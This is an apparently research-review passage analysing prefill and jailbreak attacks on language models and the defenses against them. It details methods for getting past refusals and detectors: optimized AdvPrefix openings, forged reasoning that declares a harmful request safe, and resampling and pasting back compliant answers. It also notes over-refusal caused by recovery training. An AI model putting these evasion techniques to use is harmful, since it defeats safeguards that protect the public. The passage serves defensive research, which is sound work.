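In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) developed a way to find openings for an answer that are both effective and likely under the model. They wanted to improve attacks such as GCG, not to evade a detector. GCG alters the user's message until the model itself starts its answer with a chosen target, usually "Sure, here is" followed by the request.

They found two faults in this target. Llama-3 usually starts with "Here" and rarely with "Sure", so the search had to force an unlikely opening. Even when a model wrote the target, it often stopped there or avoided the request. In one example, the answer was introduced as an explanation of how to plant a bomb on a plane but then gave gardening advice.

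AdvPrefix has models without safety training write many candidate openings for each request, while the target model's own probabilities steer the wording toward what it finds natural. It then ranks the candidates by two criteria:

$$\max_{\hat{y}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, \hat{y} \,\|\, y_c)\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{\hat{y}} \; -\ln P_M(\hat{y} \mid x_0)$$

Here $y_c$ is the model's continuation, $r$ is 1 if a judge finds the whole answer harmful, complete and on topic and 0 otherwise, and $x_0$ is the user's message before GCG optimizes it. The first quantity is the success rate $c$, which the researchers estimate by prefilling each candidate. The second is the total surprise that a likelihood test would measure. AdvPrefix adds the two with a fixed weight, so although it wasn't designed to evade detection, it selects for openings that are harder to detect.

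On Llama-3-8B, GCG did much better with the new targets:

| What GCG could change | Success with the usual target | Success with an AdvPrefix target |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens added to the request | 12.8% | 54.6% |
| 40 tokens added to the request | 16.4% | 69.7% |
| The whole prompt, 40 tokens | 14.1% | 79.5% |

Zhu and colleagues used 50 requests and a stricter judge than most, which also counted incomplete and sarcastic answers as failures. When GCG could write the whole prompt, the new targets also raised success rates on Gemma-2-9B (from 7.4% to 51.2%), Llama-2-7B (42.1% to 72.6%) and Llama-3.1-8B (47.0% to 58.9%). These attacks go through the user's message and the model writes the opening itself, so the rates don't show how well the same openings would work as prefills, or how many a detector would catch.

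They do bear on one hope for the defense, that a likely opening commits the model to less. A sentence such as "This is an important topic" might pass any test but leaves the model free to refuse. Zhu and colleagues partly confirm this, reporting that their two criteria often conflict because longer openings tend to succeed more often but are less likely as a whole. The inequality above also implies a conflict, since a higher $c$ raises the minimum surprise.

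But the usual target was poor on both criteria, so an attacker can improve on both before having to choose between them. With 20 added tokens, the new targets cut Llama-3's outright refusals from 46% to 24% of attempts, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the model being more likely to write the new openings. Incomplete answers fell from 22% to 4%, because the openings committed the model to more of the answer. Even replacing "Sure, here is" with "Here is" made the target easier to reach, with equal or slightly better success. The conflict over length is also weaker than it sounds, because a longer opening can be less likely as a whole even if each of its words is easy to predict.

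Zhu and colleagues do not report how surprising their chosen openings were. Nguyen and colleagues, who adapted the method for their own prefills, discarded candidates with a surprise of 15 nats or more. If that figure is the total over the opening, as in the original formula, any 20-token opening they kept averaged less than 0.75 nats per token. It would not be flagged at the 0.87 threshold from the earlier example, which flagged 1% of genuine openings to all sorts of requests.

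### Imitating the model

Struppek and colleagues' generic prefills worked well against most models, including reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. But when placed in GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, they produced harmful answers to only 25% of requests.

The researchers then looked at how GPT-OSS reasons about borderline requests that were not in their test set. The model usually starts with a brief analysis of whether the request is safe. They wrote a prefill that imitated this analysis but judged the request to be safe, and the success rate rose to 92.2%. They say this took little effort. A similar imitation of Qwen3-Next Thinking's reasoning reached 54.8%, which is 22.4 points above the best generic strategy. Ending the reasoning early as well raised the rate to 83.8%.

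The imitation also degraded GPT-OSS's answers less than the other successful method, which skipped the model's reasoning and prefilled the final answer. It lowered accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 4.8 points, while nearly all the generic prefills that skipped the reasoning lowered it by 10 to 54. Harmful answers averaged 2,912 tokens with the imitation and 1,754 with the other method. Some of this difference must come from letting the model reason at all, but the results show that an attacker can imitate the model's own text without getting worse answers than by skipping the reasoning.

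The prefill both copied the model's style and declared the request safe, so these results do not show that likelihood was the reason for the success. A prefill with the same verdict in another style would separate the two effects. Struppek and colleagues also did not measure how surprising the imitation was. Most of it was probably easy to predict, but the verdict probably was not for a model that almost always refuses. Without a prefill, GPT-OSS-120B gave a harmful answer to only one request in 179, so the minimum of about 8 nats applies here too. If most of that surprise falls on the few words that give the verdict, a test of single tokens or short windows might detect them, while a mean over the whole analysis would hide them.

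Text can also sound like a model's writing without being likely for that model. Asvin G. and Lindsey show that Llama and Qwen gave similar-sounding answers to the same question, but each model was more certain when it continued its own answer. An attacker who asks another model to imitate the target might therefore fool a reader and still leave a detectable signal. If the attacker finds words to which the model assigns high probability, the entropy signal should weaken as well, because it responds to surprising text. Comparing the text with a stored topic might still work, but it helps little against prefills that stay on topic.

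Wang and colleagues tested imitation in their study of harmless preferences. As in their main test, the tested model wrote the inserted text itself, but the researchers now gave it five of its own ordinary answers to imitate. The table shows how often each model then flagged text that opposed its preference:

| Model and inserted text | Without examples | With five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning | 34% | 6% |
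| Claude Opus 4.5, start of the answer | 35% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier answer | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 89% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, start of the answer | 66% | 3% |

The same model wrote both versions, so it had mostly been detecting the difference between its ordinary style and its style when told to argue for something. The fall in Opus's detection of reasoning is especially striking because, when allowed to explain such verdicts, Opus had nearly always cited the visible tag that opened the reasoning, and the imitations presumably had the tag too.

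Resistance also fell, but less, which fits the earlier finding that resistance depends mainly on whether the model disagrees with the content. Imitation would therefore most weaken a defense that asks the model who wrote the text. But the models had to answer without reasoning first, and Opus had done much better on ordinary insertions when it could reason. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the imitation test with reasoning or measure whether the imitations were more probable.

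### Changing the request

Surprise depends on the request as well as the opening, so an attacker can leave the opening alone and rewrite the request. GCG and similar attacks do this when they search for a message $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \; -\ln P_M(\hat{y} \mid x')$$

This is the total surprise of the opening after the new message, which is also what a likelihood test measures, so a successful search defeats the test as a side effect. If the surprise falls close to zero, as Zhu and colleagues report for some of their searches, the model will write the opening itself. The attacker then needs no prefill, and a detector of foreign text won't find any, because the model wrote the opening.

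A search that only partly succeeds is still useful to an attacker who can prefill. Suppose a new wording raises the chance that the model complies from 0.01% to 1%. The wording alone still fails 99 times in 100, but it lowers the minimum surprise of an opening that works half the time from 8.5 nats to 3.9, and the attacker can prefill such an opening. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion's attack on Claude 2.1 combined a prefill with a crafted prompt that never worked alone, and together they worked for most or all requests. They did not measure whether the prompt had made the prefill more likely.

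GCG takes a lot of computation. A typical run uses 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a 20-token suffix, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The search also needs the model's weights, and the suffix is usually gibberish that a perplexity filter on user messages can catch. If a company checks both the user's message and the assistant turn, the attacker has to find a natural request that also makes the harmful opening likely, which is harder than passing either check alone. But people can do this without a search algorithm, by inventing a role-play or another pretext that makes the model more willing to comply.

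### Pasting back the model's own answer

Instead of guessing what the model would write, an attacker can get the text from the model itself. They send the request repeatedly until the model happens to comply, then copy the start of that answer into a new conversation as a prefill. No detector can tell an exact copy from the original, and this limits how many such attacks any detector can catch.

Let $E$ be the event that the model complies on its own, with probability $p$ as before. Let $F$ be the event that the test flags a genuine answer to this request, with probability $a$. The attacker's text is a random draw from the answers in $E$, so the chance that the test flags it is

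$$P(F \mid E) = \frac{P(F \cap E)}{P(E)} \;\le\; \frac{P(F)}{P(E)} = \frac{a}{p}$$

The inequality holds because the test cannot flag more complying answers than it flags answers in total. The proof makes no assumption about how the test works, so it covers likelihood tests, classifiers that read internal activity, and questions put to the model, provided that they use only what a new conversation contains. If the attacker pastes back only the first words, $a$ is the share of genuine openings that the test flags, and the limit is the same.

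The table shows the highest share of these attacks that a test could catch, and how many tries the attacker needs on average to obtain one complying answer:

| How often the model complies ($p$) | Limit if $a$ = 0.1% | Limit if $a$ = 1% | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| 1% | 10% | None | 100 |
| 0.1% | None | None | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | None | None | 10,000 |

"None" means that $a$ is at least as large as $p$, so the test could flag every complying answer without exceeding its allowance of false alarms. In that case, the proof guarantees neither success for the attacker nor protection for the company. A poor test could still use up its false alarms on unusual refusals and miss the attacks.

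With the rough estimate of 1.5% for DeepSeek-R1, a test that flags 0.1% of genuine answers would catch at most about 7% of pasted ones. For Qwen3-2507 Instruct, whose average $p$ is below 0.015%, there is usually no limit on the share the test could catch. Evasion is therefore most reliable against models that sometimes comply anyway. Attackers have the least need for a prefill with these models, because anyone who can get one complying answer in 100 tries already has a harmful answer.

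Pasting sampled text back can still be worthwhile. Models sometimes start to comply and then stop, so a promising opening may be easier to obtain than a complete harmful answer, and the attacker can continue from it many times. A full answer can also serve as a forged earlier turn that makes the model more willing to answer the next question. Attackers can also combine sampling with a new wording of the request. If the new wording raises $p$ from 0.01% to 1%, the average number of tries falls from 10,000 to 100, and a test that flags 0.1% of genuine answers to the new request could then catch at most 10% of the pasted ones.

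Wang and colleagues found something similar with harmless preferences. Inserted text steered Claude Opus 4.5 much more easily on questions where its own answers varied than on questions it answered the same way every time. When its answers varied, Opus would sometimes have taken the inserted position by itself. It was about equally likely to flag the text on both kinds of question.

### What a company could do about it

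The limit depends on how often the test flags genuine answers to that request, and a company could accept a very high rate for harmful requests. If someone asks how to make a nerve agent, the company loses little by flagging everything except a refusal, which would catch every pasted answer that complies. But the company would have to know that the request is harmful, and in that case it could refuse without checking who wrote the text.

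Giving each request its own threshold partly achieves this without a separate judgment of harm, because the model's tendency to refuse serves as a harm classifier. The threshold stops working when the attacker disguises the request well enough that the model no longer refuses reliably, because $p$ has risen.

Strict treatment of harmful content would also block some legitimate work. Zhu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B to judge whether answers were harmful, and it sometimes refused. They got past these refusals by prefilling its response with an affirmative phrase. A detector could not easily tell this prefill, which followed a message full of harmful text, from an attack.

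Usage limits would make sampling harder. A company that hosts a model can notice an account that sends the same dangerous request 10,000 times. Even a mediocre detector helps if the company acts on repeated alarms. An attacker whose text has a 50% chance of being flagged has a 0.1% chance of making ten attempts without an alarm. But the company would have to avoid punishing customers for false alarms, which also add up over many conversations.

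None of this restrains someone who has the weights. At 20 tokens per opening, 10,000 tries take 200,000 tokens, which is not much to generate on their own hardware. They could also skip the sampling and search directly for the most probable complying opening. The $a/p$ limit does not cover text chosen this way, but they can test the text privately against a copy of the detector. If a hosted model's weights are secret, an attacker might practice on a similar downloadable model, although text that is likely under one model can be unlikely under another.

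### Results with optimized prefills

Nguyen and colleagues are the only researchers known to have used AdvPrefix openings as prefills and then asked the models about them. Their data allow an imperfect comparison between optimized text and "Sure, here is".

They drew their harmful requests from four collections. When no candidate passed the limit of 15 nats, they used "Sure, here is" instead, which happened for less than 2% of requests in HarmBench and SocialHarmBench but for 91% to 100% in JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. Such a sharp split is hard to explain by likelihood alone. The rates were also nearly identical for all nine models the researchers ran themselves, although the limit was supposed to be applied to each model's own probabilities.

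Across the five models with a full breakdown, the prefills changed the safety verdict on 34% to 59% of requests in the first two collections, compared with 2% to 12% in JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. This suggests that tailored openings are more effective, though the collections also contain different requests. The low rates in JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT leave too few cases to compare how well the models recognized the two kinds of text. Qwen3-8B, for example, had only eight across both.

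A separate check gives a better comparison, because the researchers also tried "Sure, here is" as a fixed prefill. The table gives the recognition gap on the intention question, in percentage points:

| Model | Gap with "Sure, here is" | Gap with mostly optimized openings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.2 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.0 | 42.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.4 | 9.8 |
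| Gemma-3-27B | 21.7 | 13.1 |

The gap fell for two models and rose slightly for three, so optimized text was not consistently harder to recognize. Three other fixed openings gave similarly mixed results. The open-weight models seem to have disowned these answers mainly because they were harmful, and likelier words do not make an answer less harmful. This may be why the results differ from the imitation test, in which Claude models almost stopped flagging inserted text. Those models were judging harmless text, where style was one of the few things they could go by.

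Neither experiment shows how well a likelihood test would work. Nguyen and colleagues had to compute the surprise of every candidate opening to choose among them, but they did not report how those values compared with the surprise of the models' own openings. That comparison would have taken little extra work.

### Testing the defense against an adaptive attacker

Defenses that do well in their original tests often fail against attacks tailored to them. Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for each of 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

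Nasr and colleagues argue that a fair test should assume an attacker who knows how the defense works and has plenty of computing power. The attacker tries a text, sees how the defended model responds, and uses the result to improve the next attempt. They ran this loop with gradients, with reinforcement learning, with a search in which a language model suggested changes, and with more than 500 people in a public competition. If any of these methods breaks a defense, they do not consider it robust. They also would not call a defense secure merely because breaking it takes a day on a cluster of chips.

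Two of the broken defenses add text to the prompt to keep the model on the user's task. Existing attacks had succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against these, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. A third defense adds an optimized prompt meant to prevent harmful answers, and attacks on it succeeded 96% and 98% of the time. A system prompt warning about prefills made Claude Opus 4.5 more resistant to fixed insertions, but these results are a reason to doubt that it would work against an attacker who could adapt to it.

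Nasr and colleagues did not test a detector of foreign text, so their results are weaker evidence about a likelihood test. Such a detector also has one advantage over a warning in a prompt. If the model almost never complies with a request, any opening that works must have at least a minimum level of surprise, and no search can get below that level while the request stays the same. An adaptive attacker would probably change the request.

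No published study seems to have tested this defense against an adaptive attacker, though most of what such a test needs already exists. Researchers could take a method like AdvPrefix, replace its likelihood score with the detector's score, and search for openings that succeed without being flagged. They would have to let the attacker rewrite the request too, and set the detector's threshold beforehand using the model's genuine answers, including answers to unusual but harmless requests. They should also run the same search with prefills turned off. If attackers did as well through the user's message alone, catching every prefill would not reduce the number of harmful answers they could get.

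## Other ways to stop the same attacks

A company can stop attacks that use foreign text even if its model never recognizes the text as foreign. It can check where the text came from, judge whether the request is harmful, or train the model to abandon a response that begins harmfully, no matter who wrote the beginning. Recognition is worth building only if it adds something to these defenses.

### Checking where the text came from

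The simplest defense is to refuse prefills, as Anthropic has done since Claude 4.6. A software maker's changelog entry, Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), confirms that this also applies when Amazon or Google hosts the model. Brůna and colleagues recorded what other services did in mid-2026:

| Service | If a customer writes the start of the answer | Can the customer edit the reasoning? |
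|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The model continues it | No |
| OpenAI | The model starts a fresh answer | No |
| Gemini 3, main interface | The service rejects it | No |
| Gemini 3, compatibility interface | The model continues it | No |
| DeepSeek V4 | The model continues it | Yes |

Refusing prefills also breaks ordinary software. Agno dealt with this by adding a user message whenever a conversation ends with the assistant's words. The request then succeeds, but the text becomes a past answer instead of a prefill. An attacker can make the same change, so refusing prefills turns prefill attacks into forged-history attacks, which are often weaker.

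A company that refuses prefills may still offer ways to control the opening words of the model's answer. Brůna and colleagues list system prompts that specify the answer's form, example conversations that all begin the same way, and settings that raise the probability of chosen tokens.

Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for the company's main interface, describes one exception to the ban. When a Claude model refuses partway through an answer, the service can issue a token that lets the customer pass the unfinished text to another Claude model to continue. The customer must use the token within five minutes, and the new request must match the original except for the unfinished text. The second model therefore gets a prefill that the service can trace to a Claude model.

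### How a signature works

A signature lets the customer store text without being able to change it unnoticed. In one standard design, the company keeps a secret key $K$. When the model has written some text $r$ in a context $c$, the company's software computes a tag

$$\tau = \text{MAC}_K(c, r)$$

where MAC is a message authentication code, a function whose output nobody can predict without the key. The customer stores the tag with the text and sends both back. The software then computes the tag again and compares. If anyone has changed a word of $c$ or $r$, the tags almost certainly differ. An attacker without the key can only guess, and with a 128-bit tag a guess succeeds about once in $3 \times 10^{38}$ tries.

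This check doesn't involve the model, so it doesn't matter how likely the text is or how well it imitates the model's style. A signature can also catch text that no detector could. If an attacker copies only the first words of a genuine answer, or moves a whole answer to a conversation with a different history, the text may be natural, but the signature no longer matches. The attacker can still send the same request many times and continue from the answer they like best, because that history is genuine.

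Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning. In the AWS manual, *Thinking encryption* explains that customers receive the full reasoning encrypted in a field that the service later uses to verify that Claude wrote it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a newer check that a block of reasoning returns with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. This check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026.

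The newer check is meant to stop other developers from training models on Claude's reasoning. Without it, a user could edit the conversation before an encrypted block and get Claude to decrypt the block and print it. A jailbreaker can still forge a past answer if the customer has chosen to have the service drop blocks that fail the check. Claude then answers the edited conversation without seeing its old reasoning, which the attacker doesn't need.

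Anthropic could close the gap by also signing the visible answers and rejecting any without a valid signature. But developers have good reasons to edit histories, such as shortening a long conversation or inserting reminders. When Anthropic introduced the check on reasoning, it had to offer replacements for some of these edits, including a feature that summarizes old messages on its own servers.

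If the server keeps the conversation history, signatures are unnecessary. Anthropic has a test version of this, called a Thread, in which the customer sends only the new message and the service supplies the rest. Developers can choose not to use it, but it would help a website owner whose visitors might be attackers, because visitors cannot opt out. The chatbot plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined are an example.

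None of this stops someone who runs downloaded weights, because they can delete the check and the model will process any tokens, with or without a valid tag.

### Restoring a refusal that fades

A company can also look for harm regardless of who wrote the text. Yang and colleagues found that a harmful request produces signals of both harm and refusal inside the model before the prefill begins. Both signals weaken as the model processes the prefill. By the end, the refusal signal is about as low as it is for a harmless request, but the harm signal is still higher.

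Their defense, J-Anchor, published in November 2026, records both signals before the prefill and pushes refusal back up when it falls:

1. Find the directions. The researchers use the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates how activity in a middle layer affects the words a model writes later. From a list of refusal words such as "sorry" and a list of harm words such as "illegal", they obtain several refusal directions $u_i$ and one harm direction.

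2. Set a baseline. They measure activity along each direction on 500 harmless prompts. Every later score $z$ is the number of standard deviations above or below that average.

3. Read the anchor. At the token that labels the assistant's turn, J-Anchor records the refusal scores $z_{a,i}$ and the harm score $z_{a,H}$. The prefill comes later, so it cannot change them.

4. Decide whether to act. J-Anchor takes the larger of the main refusal score and the harm score, averages this over three layers, and leaves the request alone unless the result exceeds 0.75.

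5. Restore refusal. Each refusal direction gets a target, $z_i^\star = \rho \max(z_{a,i}, z_{a,H})$, where $\rho$ is 2 or 3 depending on the model. At each token of the prefill, J-Anchor adds whatever is missing to the model's activity $h_t$:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \|h_t\| \sum_i \sigma_i \max(z_i^\star - z_{t,i},\, 0)\, u_i$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation on harmless text. Suppose the anchor scores are 2 for refusal and 1.5 for harm, and $\rho$ is 3. The target is then 6. If the refusal score has dropped to 0.5, J-Anchor adds 5.5 standard deviations. Once the model is writing its own words, J-Anchor acts only when the score falls below the anchor score of 2.

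The researchers tested J-Anchor against a short fixed opening and a prefill made of the first 500 tokens of an uncensored model's harmful answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5-4B, the short opening succeeded on 54.1% to 89.0% of requests without a defense and at most 3.8% with J-Anchor. The 500-token prefill succeeded on 83.0% to 94.0% without a defense and at most 2.5% with J-Anchor. On a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, the 500-token prefill still succeeded on up to 11.5% of requests with J-Anchor.

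Part of this protection comes from using the harm signal to set the target. When Yang and colleagues left the harm signal out on Qwen3.5-4B, the success rate of long prefills rose from at most 1% to 9–24%, still far below the 83–92% without a defense. On Llama, it rose to 31–44%, compared with 88–90% without a defense. The evidence from Gemma is weaker, because pushing its activity in random directions also cut the success rate to 0.3%.

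### Asking for a fresh judgment

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that refusals usually come right after the header, the tokens that open the assistant's turn. The defense pauses the answer at regular intervals, copies the conversation, and inserts a new header in the copy. There the model is again at the start of a turn, where it is most likely to refuse, but the harmful text is already in its context.

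In one version, the model writes up to 20 tokens after the inserted header, and the company stops the real answer if those tokens contain a refusal. In the other, a simple classifier uses the model's activity at the header to classify the text as harmful or harmless, without the model writing anything. Zhang and colleagues found that as the answer gets longer, activity at the header separates harmful from harmless conversations better, while activity at the answer's last word separates them worse. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, even in a long conversation.

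With the classifier, models refused nearly 100% of prefills up to 2,500 tokens long. The version that waits for a written refusal depends more on the model's safety training. With it, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of 500-token prefills, up from fewer than 25% of even 100-token prefills without it.

A separate safety model can do almost as well. IBM's Granite Guardian, which reads the request and the answer and labels them, caught 96% to nearly 100% of the 500-token prefills given to Gemma 2 9B. It has to process the whole text for each check, which takes up to half a second on very long answers.

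Yang and colleagues compared J-Anchor with both versions of Any-Depth Alignment. The table shows the range across their four models. The refusal rates were measured without prefills on XSTest, the collection of safe requests that sound dangerous. Two different models judged what counted as a refusal.

| | No defense | New header, written refusal | New header, classifier | J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
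| Success of 500-token prefills | 82–94% | 0–33% | 0–9% | 0–12% |
| Safe requests refused, judged by WildGuard | 4–12% | 26–48% | 8–60% | 6–16% |
| Safe requests refused, judged by DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3–9% | 12–20% | 3–13% | 5–16% |

Any-Depth Alignment refuses far too many safe requests in the main results, which use WildGuard as the judge. But with DeepSeek as the judge, the classifier version refused fewer safe requests than J-Anchor on all four models. The comparison also put the version with written refusals at a disadvantage, because the researchers looked for a wider set of refusal phrases on harmless requests than on harmful ones. In Zhang and colleagues' own test on Gemma 2 9B, the classifier stopped only 0.4% of XSTest answers. J-Anchor has a clearer advantage in mathematics. On Qwen3.5-4B, the classifier version cut accuracy on a set of hard problems from 92% to 80%, while J-Anchor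 cut it only to 90%.

Neither paper tested a prefill designed to beat its defense. The main experiments on Any-Depth Alignment used prefills from a GPT model fine-tuned to give harmful answers, and these prefills were not designed around the defense's checks. For J-Anchor, Yang and colleagues optimized three kinds of user prompt against the undefended model and then tried them on the defended one. They also ran Crescendo, which leads the model toward harm over several messages and was the only attack that adapted to the defended model's replies. When followed by a 500-token prefill, Crescendo succeeded on 89 of 100 requests without the defense and 14 with it.

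J-Anchor triggered at some point in 84 of those 100 conversations, and only one of the 84 ended in a harmful answer. It never triggered in the other 16, and 13 of those ended in a harmful answer. An attacker would therefore try to keep it from triggering by disguising the request, which also weakens a likelihood test.

### Training the model to recover

With downloadable models, the defense has to be in the weights. Qi and colleagues, who showed that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens, proposed training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. For a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $\hat{y}$ and a refusal $r$, the training minimizes

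$$-\ln P_M(r \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

The model learns to refuse from the middle of an answer, and it makes no difference whether the beginning could have been its own.

The protection weakens with longer prefills. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a version of Gemma 2 9B with this training refused 47% to 61% of 500-token prefills, compared with at most 1.3% for the original. The protection was also easy to undo by accident. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions, the refusal rate on 100-token prefills fell from 90% to 10%. This is a serious weakness in downloadable models, because people often fine-tune them.

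Recovery training can also make a model refuse too much. Coalson and Hong (2026) used it as a baseline in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* and found that Llama 3 8B answered 98% of a small set of safe but dangerous-sounding requests before the training and 26% after it. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* describes similar training for reasoning models, in which the task is close to what a model would have to do after an attacker forged its thoughts.

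Coalson and Hong's own method tries to give the model several independent ways to refuse. They find a direction in the model's activity that controls refusal, remove it, and train the model to refuse without it. Then they find the new direction the model has come to rely on, remove both, and train again, for ten rounds. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span all the refusal directions found so far, the removal is

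$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^{\top}h$$

They apply it at every layer while training the model to refuse. After training, an attack that suppresses one refusal direction leaves others in place.

This reduced the average success rate of prefill attacks from 49.6% to 21.7% across five models and openings of 5 to 25 tokens. The resulting rate varied widely between models. It was at most 5.5% on three of them, but between 83.5% and 87.5% on Llama 3 8B. That model had done best of the five against attacks through the user's message, with an average attack success rate of 0.5%, even though the researchers had optimized three of the six attacks directly against the defended models. We can therefore infer little about how well a model resists prefills from its strong resistance to adaptive prompts, and Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may need training on prefills as well.

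*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is mainly a defense against people removing refusal by editing a model's weights. It trains the model so that harmful and harmless requests look alike along the direction such an edit would target. To protect against prefills, it also trains the model to refuse after an agreeing opening, drawn at random from a pool of 86 at every step. The openings range from plain promises to headings and numbered lists, and none appears in the test.

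On Qwen2.5-7B, the average harm score after a prefill (from 0 to 1) fell from 0.10 without a defense to 0.02 with INSEP. It was 0.06 with INSEP but without the training on openings, so the varied openings account for about half of the improvement. The prefills in this test were fairly weak, and Brugere and colleagues did not search for openings that get past the trained model's defense.

Anyone who fine-tunes the model on harmful examples can still undo the defense. After 100 steps of this fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-1B had a harm score of 0.72 with INSEP and 0.73 without it.

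### Comparing the defenses

| Defense | Needs control of the server | Effect on legitimate prefills | Works on downloaded weights | Tested against an attacker who adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing prefills | Yes | Blocks them all | No | Doesn't depend on the wording |
| Signed or server-held history | Yes | Blocks unapproved edits | No | Doesn't depend on the wording |
| Likelihood test | Yes | Flags the unlikely ones | No | No |
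| Asking the model who wrote the text | Yes | May flag them | No | No, but imitating the model's style defeats it |
| Any-Depth Alignment | Yes | Not measured | No | Not with prefills |
| J-Anchor | Yes | Not measured | No | Only with a multi-message attack |
| Training to recognize foreign text | No | Not measured | Yes | No |
| Recovery training | No | Not measured | Yes, until someone fine-tunes the model | With user prompts, not prefills |
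| Fail-closed alignment | No | Not measured | Yes | With user prompts, not prefills |
| INSEP | No | Not measured | Yes, until someone fine-tunes the model | Partly with weight edits, not with prefills |

"No" in the fourth column means the user can switch the defense off. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this about their own method and recommend it only where the company runs the model.

On a company's own servers, a likelihood test is mainly useful for conversation histories that the company lets customers edit, since signatures or stored transcripts can verify the others. Even for editable histories, checks for harm are an alternative, and they already stop most prefills in published tests. For downloaded weights, the options are different kinds of training. Recovery training has reduced the success rate of prefill attacks, whereas the one published attempt to train recognition increased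 it on most models.

The many "not measured" entries are a gap in this research. J-Anchor and Any-Depth Alignment should have little effect when a developer prefills `{`, because they respond to signs of harm and a product description has none. Recovery training might interfere with such prefills if it teaches a model to treat any opening it is given as suspect. Testing this would require only a set of harmless requests with ordinary prefills.

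Recognition can also distort safety tests. In a test that starts a model partway through some misbehavior, a model that notices the insertion may stop for that reason alone. It would then look safer than it is when it starts the misbehavior itself. Signatures don't cause this problem, because a company can switch off the check for its testers without changing the model.
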